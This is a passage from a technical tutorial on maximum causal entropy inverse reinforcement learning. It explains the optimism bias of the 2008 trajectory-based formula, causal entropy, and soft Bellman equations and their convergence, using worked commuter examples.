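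If the agent receives the reward once, on arrival, and discounts the second step by $\gamma$, the sure path returns $\gamma$ and the shortcut has an expected return of −49.5. The formula gives the shortcut an effective value of $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$, because the bad outcome adds only $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$ to its weight. The shortcut is therefore more probable than the sure path whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.31. Even with $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut gets a probability of 36%, compared with about $10^{-22}$ under the causal model. Changing the −100 to −1,000,000 would not visibly change the 36%.

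Raising the value of the goal makes the error worse. If the goal is worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives the shortcut a probability of 58%. Gleave and Toyer point out that no real policy could produce the resulting distributions. If a transition has probability $\epsilon$, a trajectory that uses it can have a probability of at most $\epsilon$, whatever its return. Under the formula, that trajectory's probability approaches 1 as its return grows.

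### What happens to the inferred reward

When a model with the wrong account of chance is fitted to behaviour, it has to make up for the error in the reward. Suppose the commuter really behaves as the causal model predicts and takes the bridge route on 27% of mornings. Over many mornings the learner sees the motorway 73.1% of the time, the open bridge 13.4% and the closed bridge 13.4%. If each of the three has its own reward weight, matching these frequencies under the 2008 formula requires

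$$\frac{\tfrac12 e^{r_{\text{open}}}}{e^{r_{\text{motorway}}}} = \frac{0.134}{0.731} \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{open}} = r_{\text{motorway}} - 1,$$

and the same calculation gives $r_{\text{closed}} = r_{\text{motorway}} - 1$. The learner concludes that the commuter doesn't care whether the bridge is open. If it inferred any preference for an open bridge, the formula would predict that the commuter finds it open more than half the time, and the data rule that out. The model fits the demonstrations perfectly and gets the reward wrong.

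The causal model can't determine the two bridge rewards from this one decision either. It only requires their average to be 1 below the motorway's reward. The true values of 3 and −3 meet that requirement, but the 2008 formula excludes them.

The error shows up when the environment changes. Suppose repairs raise the chance of an open bridge to 90%. The bridge route now has an expected return of 2.4, and the commuter takes it 80% of the time, but the reward inferred by the 2008 formula still predicts 27%.

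The pseudocode in the 2008 paper doesn't quite implement the formula, and it makes a different error. Its backward pass uses the expected exponential, but its forward pass computes visit counts with the true transition probabilities. The visit counts therefore have the bridge open half the time, while the action probabilities still come from the optimistic values. If we fix the two bridge rewards at 3 and −3, the motorway reward must be 3.31 for this procedure to explain the commuter's behaviour, which is higher than the reward for an open bridge. A learner using this procedure would infer a strong preference for safety in a commuter who was only taking the odds into account.

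### A derivation from KL divergence

The 2008 formula has a better justification than the one its creators gave. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it without assuming anything about $Z$. They start from the part of a trajectory's probability that comes from the environment alone:

$$q(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

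They then look for the distribution $p$ that minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. The calculation with Lagrange multipliers is the same as in the deterministic case, except that $\log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$ replaces $\log p(\tau)$, and it gives

$$p(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\, e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}.$$

This is exactly the 2008 formula. In a deterministic environment, $q$ is the same for every feasible trajectory from a given start, so the problem reduces to maximising Shannon entropy.

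The derivation also connects the formula to relative entropy IRL, a 2011 method by Boularias and colleagues that keeps behaviour close to a baseline policy in the real environment. Snoswell and colleagues show that MaxEnt IRL is the special case of relative entropy IRL in which trajectories have equal length and the baseline policy picks actions uniformly at random. This lets them adapt the sampling algorithm for relative entropy IRL, which doesn't need the transition probabilities, though they warn that it may be biased towards shorter demonstrations.

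The formula is free of the entropy bias because $q$ in the derivation already includes the environment's randomness. Shifting $p$ toward actions with more random outcomes therefore gains nothing.

But the optimism remains. The constraints require $p$ to match the features and to add up to 1, and they don't require its transitions to have their real probabilities. Writing $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to and including state $s_t$, and leaving out the starting state, we can split the divergence into two parts:

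$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid h_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}\Big].$$

The first part is the negative entropy of the actions, and the second is a penalty for departing from the real probabilities. Because the penalty is finite, a large enough reward outweighs it. Raising the bridge's chance of being open from 50% to 99.75% adds a penalty of 0.68 and increases the expected return of the bridge route from 0 to 2.99. Subtracting the penalty from this return gives 2.31, the same effective value as before.

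The distribution $p$ can therefore be as close as possible to the environment's dynamics without obeying them. No policy can make the bridge open 99.75% of the time, which is a problem for Snoswell and colleagues' suggestion that $p$ be read as a policy that can vary over time. The formula would be right if the agent could change the transition probabilities and were penalised for doing so. An ordinary demonstrator can't change them, so the obvious repair is to require $p$ to use the real ones. The second part of the divergence is then zero, and minimising the rest means maximising causal entropy, the entropy of each action given what has happened so far.

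Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two approaches in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each gains or loses by sharing a square with each of the others. A move succeeds with a probability between 20% and 100%, depending on the agent. The researchers generated behaviour from optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons, then trained each model on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested it on a sixth.

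Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than a 2008-style trajectory model. The optimism can therefore hurt prediction in practice, but the simulated agents planned using the true probabilities, which favours a model that does the same. Human data would be needed to show how much the difference matters for people, who may misjudge the odds themselves.

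### When the bias is negligible

In a deterministic environment the bias is zero, so it doesn't affect the taxi results. In a random one, its size depends on how much the return varies by chance. If an action's possible returns span a range of $w$, its effective value exceeds its expected return by at most $w^2/8$, by Hoeffding's lemma. With a range of 0.5, the excess is at most about 0.03, which changes the odds between a risky action and a safe one by about 3%. The excess can add up over a long trajectory with many such risks.

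The excess also cancels if every action carries the same risk. For example, if bad weather adds the same delay to both of the commuter's routes, the formula gives the right probability for each route, although it still overstates the chance of good weather.

The formula can misvalue actions even when the environment is almost deterministic. Suppose an action returns 0 99% of the time and −100 otherwise. Its expected return is −1, but its effective value is about −0.01 because the rare loss barely affects it. If the rare outcome is +10 instead, the expected return is 0.1 but the effective value is 5.4.

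The scale of the reward also matters. A learner usually infers large reward weights from a demonstrator who chooses very consistently. If we multiply every return in the bridge example by 10, the causal model gives the bridge route a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The 2008 formula assigns the bridge route a value of 29.3 and the motorway a value of 10, so it gives the bridge route a probability of almost 1.

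## What is causal entropy?

Causal entropy measures the randomness in an agent's choices, excluding the randomness in the environment. It conditions each action only on the states and actions up to that point, not on future states. For example, a commuter choosing a road at home doesn't yet know whether the bridge will be open.

### Conditioning on the past only

Let $S = S_{0:T}$ be the sequence of states and $A = A_{0:T-1}$ the sequence of actions. The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states is

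$$P(A \mid S) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(A_t \mid S_{0:T}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

Every factor conditions on the whole sequence of states, including those that come after the action. The causally conditioned probability, which Gerhard Kramer introduced in 1998 and marked with a double bar, uses only the states up to the moment of choice:

$$P(A \,\|\, S) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

If the agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state and step, this is the product of those probabilities, $\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$. Multiplying it by the environment's factor, $q(\tau)$ from earlier, gives the probability of the trajectory. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, accordingly describe their task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL, the agent is the unknown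 process and the environment is the known one.

Ordinary conditioning works when all the information is available in advance. For example, a program that labels the words of a sentence as nouns or verbs can read the whole sentence before choosing the first label. But a commuter has to make decisions before knowing how the rest of the trip will go.

The idea comes from the study of two-way communication. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace it to work by Hans Marko in the 1960s. Marko wanted to measure separately how much each of two parties influences the other, and he applied his measures to the behaviour of a pair of monkeys. In 1990 James Massey defined the directed information from one sequence to another. From states to actions it is

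$$I(S \to A) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} I(S_{0:t}; A_t \mid A_{0:t-1}),$$

where each term is the number of bits that the states so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal. Massey used the quantity to bound how fast a sender can transmit over a channel when the sender also sees what the receiver gets.

### Why ordinary conditional entropy comes out lower

The causal entropy is the expected value of minus the log of the causally conditioned probability:

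$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(A \,\|\, S)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

The ordinary conditional entropy $H(A \mid S)$ is never larger, because learning about the future can only reduce the average uncertainty about an action.

Suppose a commuter tosses a fair coin at home to choose between the motorway and the streets. The motorway gets them to the junction early three times in four, and the streets once in four. At the junction, whether or not they are early, they toss the coin again to choose between two roads to work. Each choice has 1 bit of entropy given what came before it, so the causal entropy is 2 bits.

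If an observer later learns that the commuter reached the junction early, the probability that the commuter took the motorway is 3/4. This reduces the uncertainty about the first choice from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, and the conditional entropy is 1.811 bits. However, learning the arrival time afterwards does not change how random the choice was when the commuter made it.

The directed information from states to actions equals $H(A) - H(A \,\|\, S)$, which is zero here because the commuter ignores the time. Mutual information, the usual measure of dependence, is $H(A) - H(A \mid S) = 0.189$ bits. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that the road influences the arrival time and not the other way around.

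A learner that maximised conditional entropy would prefer actions that are hard to infer from the states that follow. Suppose a commuter can leave home by three roads, one to a northern junction and two to a southern one, and there are no features to match. Arriving at the northern junction reveals which road the commuter took, while arriving at the southern one leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty. Conditional entropy is therefore highest when the commuter never takes the northern road, whereas causal entropy is highest when each road has a probability of one third.

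### How trajectory entropy splits

When Gleave and Toyer split trajectory entropy into a part from the environment and a part from the actions, the second part is the causal entropy. The split depends on taking states and actions in the order in which they happen. Taking all the states first and then all the actions gives the same total but divides it differently. For the commuter at the junction:

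| Order | States | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As events happen | 0.811 bits | 2 bits | 2.811 bits |
| All states, then all actions | 1 bit | 1.811 bits | 2.811 bits |

Only the first row separates the environment's randomness from the commuter's.

The definition lets an agent use its whole history, but doing so never increases causal entropy. Suppose the agent in the earlier two-leg commute tosses one coin at home to choose between "motorway all the way" and "streets all the way". Its causal entropy is 1 bit, since the first choice determines the second. Tossing a separate coin for each leg gives 2 bits and the same average mileage. In general, we can replace an agent that uses its history with one that ignores how it reached the current state but takes each action as often as the original did in each state at each step. The feature expectations stay the same if features are totals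 over steps, and the causal entropy stays the same or increases. The solution therefore needs only the current state and the step number.

### The constrained problem

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues posed the problem of finding the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations:

$$\max_\pi\; H(A \,\|\, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(S_t, A_t)\Big] = \mu(E), \quad \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) = 1 \;\text{ for all } t, s.$$

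The transition probabilities are fixed, which removes the optimism of the 2008 formula.

As in the deterministic case, the features get multipliers $\theta$, and now each state at each step also gets a multiplier $\lambda_t(s)$ to make its action probabilities add up to 1. Writing $r_\theta = \theta^\top \phi$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(r_\theta(S_t, A_t) - \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big] - \theta^\top \mu(E) + \sum_{t,s} \lambda_t(s)\Big(\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) - 1\Big).$$

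Changing $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ affects only trajectories that pass through $s$ at step $t$, and $d_t(s)$, the probability of being there, depends only on earlier choices. The change alters the reward and entropy at that step and also how often the agent goes on to whatever follows $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d_t(s)\Big( r_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - 1 + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t' > t} \big(r_\theta(S_{t'}, A_{t'}) - \log \pi_{t'}(A_{t'} \mid S_{t'})\big) \,\Big|\, s, a\Big]\Big) + \lambda_t(s) = 0.$$

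For any state the agent can reach, we can divide by $d_t(s)$ and rearrange:

$$\log \pi_t(a \mid s) = \underbrace{r_\theta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'>t} r_\theta(S_{t'}, A_{t'}) \,\Big|\, s,a\Big]}_{\text{expected reward from now on}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'>t} -\log \pi_{t'}(A_{t'} \mid S_{t'}) \,\Big|\, s,a\Big]}_{\text{expected entropy of later choices}} - c_t(s).$$

The constant $c_t(s)$ is the same for every action, so it only normalises the probabilities. An action is more probable if it leads to more reward or leaves more room for random choices later. The formula averages over the environment's outcomes using their true probabilities, and no transition probability appears inside a logarithm, so uncertain results do not in themselves make an action more probable.

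For example, suppose the motorway goes straight to work and the streets pass a café. The only feature counts café stops, and the demonstrator stops on one morning in four. There are three kinds of morning: motorway, streets with a stop, and streets without one. The stop must have probability 0.25, and entropy is highest when the other two have equal probability, 0.375 each. The commuter therefore takes the streets with probability 0.625 and, on passing the café, stops with probability $0.25/0.625 = 0.4$.

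At the café, the odds of stopping are 0.4 to 0.6, so a stop has a reward of $\theta = \log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.405$. At home, the streets have an expected reward of $0.4 \times (-0.405) \approx -0.162$, and the later choice has an expected entropy of 0.673 in natural units, for a total of 0.511. The motorway has no reward and no later choices, so the log odds of taking the streets should also be 0.511, which matches $\log(0.625/0.375)$. In this model the commuter takes the streets more often than the motorway, even though a stop has a negative reward, because the streets lead to another choice.

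The condition does not yet give an explicit formula for the policy, because its right-hand side contains the policy's own later probabilities. No later probabilities appear at the last action, so a recursion can start there and work backwards.

### Is the problem convex?

Setting derivatives to zero is safest when a problem is convex, because any solution is then globally optimal. Ziebart and colleagues minimise the negative causal entropy and treat this problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer call it "not convex in general". Both are right because they use different variables.

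Gleave and Toyer's variables are the action probabilities at each step. In the café example these are $p$, the probability of taking the streets, and $q$, the probability of stopping once there. The feature constraint is $pq = 0.25$, which is a curve. A convex problem must allow every average of two permitted solutions, and here the average of two points on the curve generally lies off it:

| Policy | Takes the streets ($p$) | Stops when passing ($q$) | Stops per morning | Causal entropy |
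|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely passes, always stops | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Always passes, sometimes stops | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Average of their action probabilities | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.39 | 1.55 bits |
| Average of their visit counts | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.56 bits |

Ziebart and colleagues' claim is about the causally conditioned probabilities $P(A \,\|\, S)$, which are products of action probabilities along a whole trajectory. In the example, the products are $1-p$, $pq$ and $p(1-q)$. Feature expectations are linear in these products because the environment's factor is fixed. The rule that later states cannot influence earlier actions is also linear in them. The paper's notation can be confusing because the displayed problem lists the per-step probabilities as the variables, while the proof is about the products.

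The number of products grows exponentially with the horizon, but expected visit counts, known as occupancy measures, give the same convexity with far fewer variables. Let $\rho_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The counts must agree with the starting distribution and satisfy a conservation rule, under which the visits to a state equal the flow into it:

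$$\sum_a \rho_{t+1}(s', a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho_t(s,a).$$

This rule is linear, and so are the feature expectations $\sum_{t,s,a} \rho_t(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$. The causal entropy becomes

$$-\sum_{t,s,a} \rho_t(s,a) \log \frac{\rho_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho_t(s,a')},$$

which is concave in $\rho$. Maximising a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it has 200 variables, compared with about $10^{13}$ sequences of states and actions.

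We can recover the policy by dividing each count by the total for its state, $\pi_t(a \mid s) = \rho_t(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho_t(s,a')$. The last row of the table shows the policy computed this way, which is the maximum causal entropy solution. The optimal policy is unique at every state it can reach. If two optimal policies differed, they would first differ at some state that both reach equally often, and averaging their visit counts would strictly increase the entropy there.

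The two versions describe the same policies and assign them the same entropy. Gleave and Toyer's problem isn't convex in its own variables, but they apply the standard method for convex problems anyway. This works because the version written in visit counts is convex.

### When the multipliers give the right answer

Solving for $\theta$ instead of the constrained problem requires strong duality, meaning that both approaches give the same optimal value. Ziebart and colleagues name two conditions that ensure it.

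The feature expectations must be achievable under the given transition probabilities. This holds if the demonstrator acts in the same environment and we know the true averages, but averages from a finite sample may not be achievable. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge route on ten mornings and finds the bridge open on seven, while the model gives it a 50% chance of being open. If open and closed bridges are separate features, no policy can match these averages, because the two features have equal expected counts under every policy.

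The distribution must also have full support, meaning every action has a positive probability. A demonstrator who never stops at the café violates this condition, like the driver whose trips had no left turns. Matching the features only to within a tolerance again deals with both problems.

### Problems without an end

With no final step, a commuter who tosses a fair coin every day adds 1 bit a day forever, and the total causal entropy is infinite. Discounting keeps it finite. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, use the definition

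$$H_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the daily coin toss has a discounted causal entropy of 10 bits. Entropy needs the same discount as reward. If only reward were discounted, the weight of entropy relative to reward would grow nearly 200-fold over 50 steps. In the stationarity condition, every term $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

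Discounting gives early steps more weight, which makes little sense for a process that has been running for years. The alternative is the average causal entropy per step, which Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, define as

$$H_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\big].$$

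The daily coin toss now scores 1 bit. This version assumes the environment is ergodic, meaning that under every policy, the share of time spent in each state settles to the same value wherever the process starts. Two unconnected road networks would violate this assumption, because a commuter's average would depend on which network they started in.

With discounting, the visit count $\rho(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the average version, it is the long-run share of steps on which the agent does so. The conservation rule remains linear in both. The average ignores anything that happens only finitely often, so a random choice that the agent makes once adds nothing to it, whereas with discounting a single early random choice counts almost in full.

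## How is the soft-optimal policy computed?

A backward recursion solves the stationarity condition, and it differs from ordinary planning in a single operation.

### From the stationarity condition to the soft Bellman equations

Let the soft Q value of an action be its reward plus the discounted reward and entropy expected afterwards:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'>t} \gamma^{t'-t}\big(r_\theta(S_{t'},A_{t'}) - \log \pi_{t'}(A_{t'} \mid S_{t'})\big)\,\Big|\, s,a\Big].$$

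If we also write $V_t(s)$ for the constant $c_t(s)$, the stationarity condition becomes

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

The action probabilities must add up to 1, which determines $V$:

$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a).$$

To get a recursion for $Q$, we separate the next step from the rest of the sum. The part from the next step onwards is the expected value of $Q_{t+1}(S',A') - \log \pi_{t+1}(A' \mid S')$, where $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action. Since $\log \pi_{t+1} = Q_{t+1} - V_{t+1}$, this difference equals $V_{t+1}(S')$ whichever action the agent takes. Therefore

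$$Q_t(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

Nothing follows the last action, so its soft Q value is its reward. These are the soft Bellman equations, and Gleave and Toyer derive them in the same way. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define optimal values, have $\max_a Q_t(s,a)$ in place of the log of the sum of exponentials. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that making this substitution gives value iteration, the standard planning algorithm.

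The log-sum-exp is called a soft maximum because it is close to the largest value when that value is well above the others. For values of 10 and 0 it is 10.00005, and for 1 and 0 it is 1.31. The 2010 paper calls it "softmax", which in machine learning usually means the normalised probabilities $\exp(Q - V)$. The paper also adds a state's reward to $V$ instead of $Q$. This leaves the policy unchanged, because a reward that depends only on the state is the same for every action in that state.

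At the café in the earlier example, stopping has a soft Q value of −0.405 and driving on has 0, so $V = \log(e^{-0.405} + e^0) \approx 0.511$. This single log-sum-exp gives the same total as computing expected reward and entropy separately and adding them, as before.

In a deterministic environment without discounting, $V(s)$ is the log of $Z(s)$, the sum over routes computed in the earlier backward pass. The two methods differ only when transitions are random. The causal recursion averages $\log Z$ over the possible next states, while the 2008 recursion averages $Z$ and then takes the log. Taking the log last makes the 2008 formula overvalue the bridge route.

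### One pass backward and one forward

With a finite horizon, soft value iteration starts at the last step, computes $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ for every state, and moves back one step at a time. If every action can lead to every state, each step takes about $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ multiplications and $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ exponentials, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. That is 10 million multiplications per step for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Most real problems have far fewer possible transitions, and the number of multiplications falls in proportion.

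A program that computes the exponentials directly can fail on long trips. In standard double precision, $e^{-800}$ rounds to zero, so a state from which every route has a total reward of $-800$ would get a value of minus infinity. Subtracting the largest $Q$ before taking exponentials and adding it back after taking the log prevents this.

A forward pass then turns the policy into expected feature counts. Let $D_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. It starts from the initial distribution and follows the policy and the environment:

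$$D_0(s) = p_0(s), \qquad D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The feature expectations are the weighted total

$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{t,s,a} \gamma^t D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \phi(s,a),$$

and the learner adjusts $\theta$ according to how far they are from the demonstrator's. The pseudocode for this pass in the 2010 paper appears to contain a misprint: its update has the probability of an action where it needs the probability of the next state.

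Because the policy has separate probabilities for each step, this procedure gives exact visit counts and avoids the error in the 2008 pseudocode.

Some problems have too many states for full sweeps. Monfort, Lake and colleagues (2015) adapted the A* search algorithm to deterministic problems of this kind in *Softstar*, and reported that it needed much less computation than sampling methods. One of their tasks was to predict the pen strokes people use to draw letters. The state must record which lines the pen has already drawn, so a letter with 16 points and 15 lines has about 9.47 million states.

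Ordinary A* looks for the lowest-cost path and can ignore a path once it has found a better one. Soft values depend on a sum over all paths, so leaving any out causes an error. Softstar first explores the states that could contribute most to this sum. It uses an estimate of the remaining soft cost that is never too high, which puts an upper limit on the total weight of the unexplored paths. The search stops when that limit is small enough, and a backward pass over the explored states computes their values. The amount of computation saved depends on the problem, because a small set of paths may not account for most of the weight.

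### Temperature and the value of keeping options open

The documentation of a software library, econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, gives another way to arrive at the soft maximum. Suppose an agent in a single state chooses action probabilities $q_a$ to maximise expected value plus entropy. With a temperature $\alpha$ that sets the weight of entropy, the problem and its solution are

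$$\max_q \Big\{\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \alpha \sum_a q_a \log q_a\Big\} = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad q_a \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the maximum equals the soft V value, so soft V is the expected value of the agent's randomised choice plus the entropy of that choice.

If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the expected value equals the probability of choosing the better action, which depends on the temperature.

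| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Temperature times entropy | Soft V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.919 | 7.444 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the agent acts almost optimally, and at 10 it chooses almost at random. At the higher temperature nearly all of soft V is entropy, so a large soft V doesn't necessarily mean that the expected reward is large.

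Dividing every reward by $\alpha$ has the same effect on the policy as setting the temperature to $\alpha$, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a commuter cares twice as much about everything or has half the temperature. IRL methods normally fix the temperature at 1, so the size of $\theta$ reflects both.

The maximisation also bounds the soft maximum. Putting all the probability on the best action gives an entropy of zero, and no distribution over $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has an entropy above $\log |\mathcal{A}|$, so

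$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \log |\mathcal{A}|.$$

The same argument works for whole policies. An optimal deterministic policy earns the ordinary optimal value $V^*$ with no entropy. No policy can earn a higher return than $V^*$ or collect more than $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ of entropy per step. With discounting over an infinite horizon, this gives

$$V^*(s) \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) + \frac{\alpha \log |\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}.$$

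The soft value exceeds the ordinary optimal value by at most $\alpha \log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$, and the expected return of the soft-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by at most the same amount. Suppose a commuter chooses every day between two roads that both give zero reward. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary value is 0 and the soft value is $0.693/0.1 = 6.93$, which is the largest gap the limit allows. Lowering the temperature $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces the limit to 0.069.

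If all $n$ actions in a state have the same soft Q value $q$, the state's soft V value at temperature 1 is $q + \log n$. A state is therefore worth more if it leaves more good options open, even though the agent will use only one of them. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, this adds $\log 2$ to the value of the junction, which makes the shared road twice as probable as the separate one. A poor option adds much less. Adding a second action whose soft Q value is 5 lower than the first's raises the soft V value by only 0.007.

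### A fixed point for problems without a last step

When the horizon is infinite, the recursion has no last step to start from. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the causally conditioned probability is also no longer well defined, because it is a product of infinitely many factors below 1, and therefore states the problem in terms of policies and discounted causal entropy. Bloem and Bambos (2014) had already extended the method to infinite horizons, and they call its solutions soft Bellman policies.

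The policy no longer depends on the step, so $V$ must satisfy

$$V(s) = (BV)(s), \qquad (BV)(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\Big(r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big).$$

Soft value iteration starts from any guess and applies $B$ repeatedly. It converges because $B$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. Then $V \le W + \delta$, and replacing $W$ with $W + \delta$ raises every term in the exponent by exactly $\gamma\delta$. Adding a constant to every term of a log-sum-exp adds the same constant to the result, and raising any term never lowers it. So $BV \le BW + \gamma\delta$. Exchanging $V$ and $W$ gives the opposite inequality, and therefore

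$$\max_s |(BV)(s) - (BW)(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|.$$

When $\gamma < 1$, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so we can tell when to stop without knowing the solution. When the error in $V$ is at most $\epsilon$, the log probability of each action is wrong by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$.

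The forward pass becomes a fixed point too. The discounted number of visits to each state satisfies

$$D(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} D(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and following the policy for $k$ steps leaves out a share $\gamma^k$ of the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 steps cover 99.9% of it.

Learning a reward requires solving these equations again for every new $\theta$, which can be slow. If $\theta$ changes only slightly, starting from the previous $V$ saves many sweeps. Transport researchers face the same problem with recursive logit, a model of route choice that uses the undiscounted form of the equations. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) reports that existing methods still rely overwhelmingly on solving the equations again for each set of parameters, an approach John Rust introduced in 1987. An alternative is to treat the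 Bellman equation as a constraint and search for the parameters and the values together.

### Why the sum can diverge without discounting

Trips to a destination usually have no discount factor, and the contraction proof then gives no guarantee. Suppose a commuter can leave, which costs 0 and ends the problem, or wait, which costs 1 and brings the same choice again. The soft value must satisfy $V = \log(1 + e^{-1+V})$. Writing $z = e^V$ gives

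$$z = 1 + e^{-1} z \;\Rightarrow\; z = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-1}} \approx 1.582, \qquad V \approx 0.459.$$

The probability of waiting is $e^{(-1+V)-V} = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. The value $V$ is positive even though no action has a positive reward, because the commuter can choose when to leave.

Now suppose there are two ways of waiting, each with a reward of $-0.5$. There are $2^k$ ways to wait $k$ times before leaving, and each has a weight of $e^{-k/2}$. Their total weight is $(2e^{-0.5})^k \approx 1.213^k$, which grows with $k$ because the number of ways to wait grows faster than the weight of each one shrinks. The sum over all trips is therefore infinite, even though an ordinary planner would leave at once to avoid the negative reward. The sum converges only if the reward for each wait is below $-\log 2 \approx -0.693$.

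A program can miss this failure because the equation $z = 1 + 1.213z$ still has a solution, $z \approx -4.69$, even though $z$ is a sum of exponentials and can't be negative. The problem shows up in repeated sweeps, where $V$ keeps rising, eventually by about 0.193 per sweep. Discounting restores convergence, but the behaviour still isn't sensible. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is 2.66, and the commuter has only a 7% chance of leaving at each step, so they wait about 13 times on average before leaving.

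Monfort and colleagues describe three cases for deterministic networks. If a loop has a negative cost, the most likely plan is infinitely long. If all loops have a positive cost but there are too many of them, the most likely plan is finite but the expected length is infinite, as with the two ways of waiting. The distribution is usable only in the third case, where the expected length is finite.

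The general condition uses a matrix $M$ over all states except the destination. Its entry $M(s,s')$ is the sum of $e^{r(s,a)}$ over all actions that lead from $s$ to $s'$, so $M^k(s,s')$ is the total weight of all $k$-step paths from $s$ to $s'$ that avoid the destination. If every state can reach the destination, the soft values are finite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is below 1. This holds whenever every row of $M$ sums to less than 1. For example, if each junction in a road network has at most three onward roads, a reward below $-\log 3 \approx -1.10$ on every road guarantees convergence.

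The log of the largest eigenvalue is the highest average of reward plus entropy per step that an agent can get by never arriving. With two ways of waiting, it is $-0.5 + 0.693 = 0.193$, the rate at which $V$ rose. In these terms, the condition also covers random environments. Any policy that can go on forever must have a negative long-run average of reward plus causal entropy.

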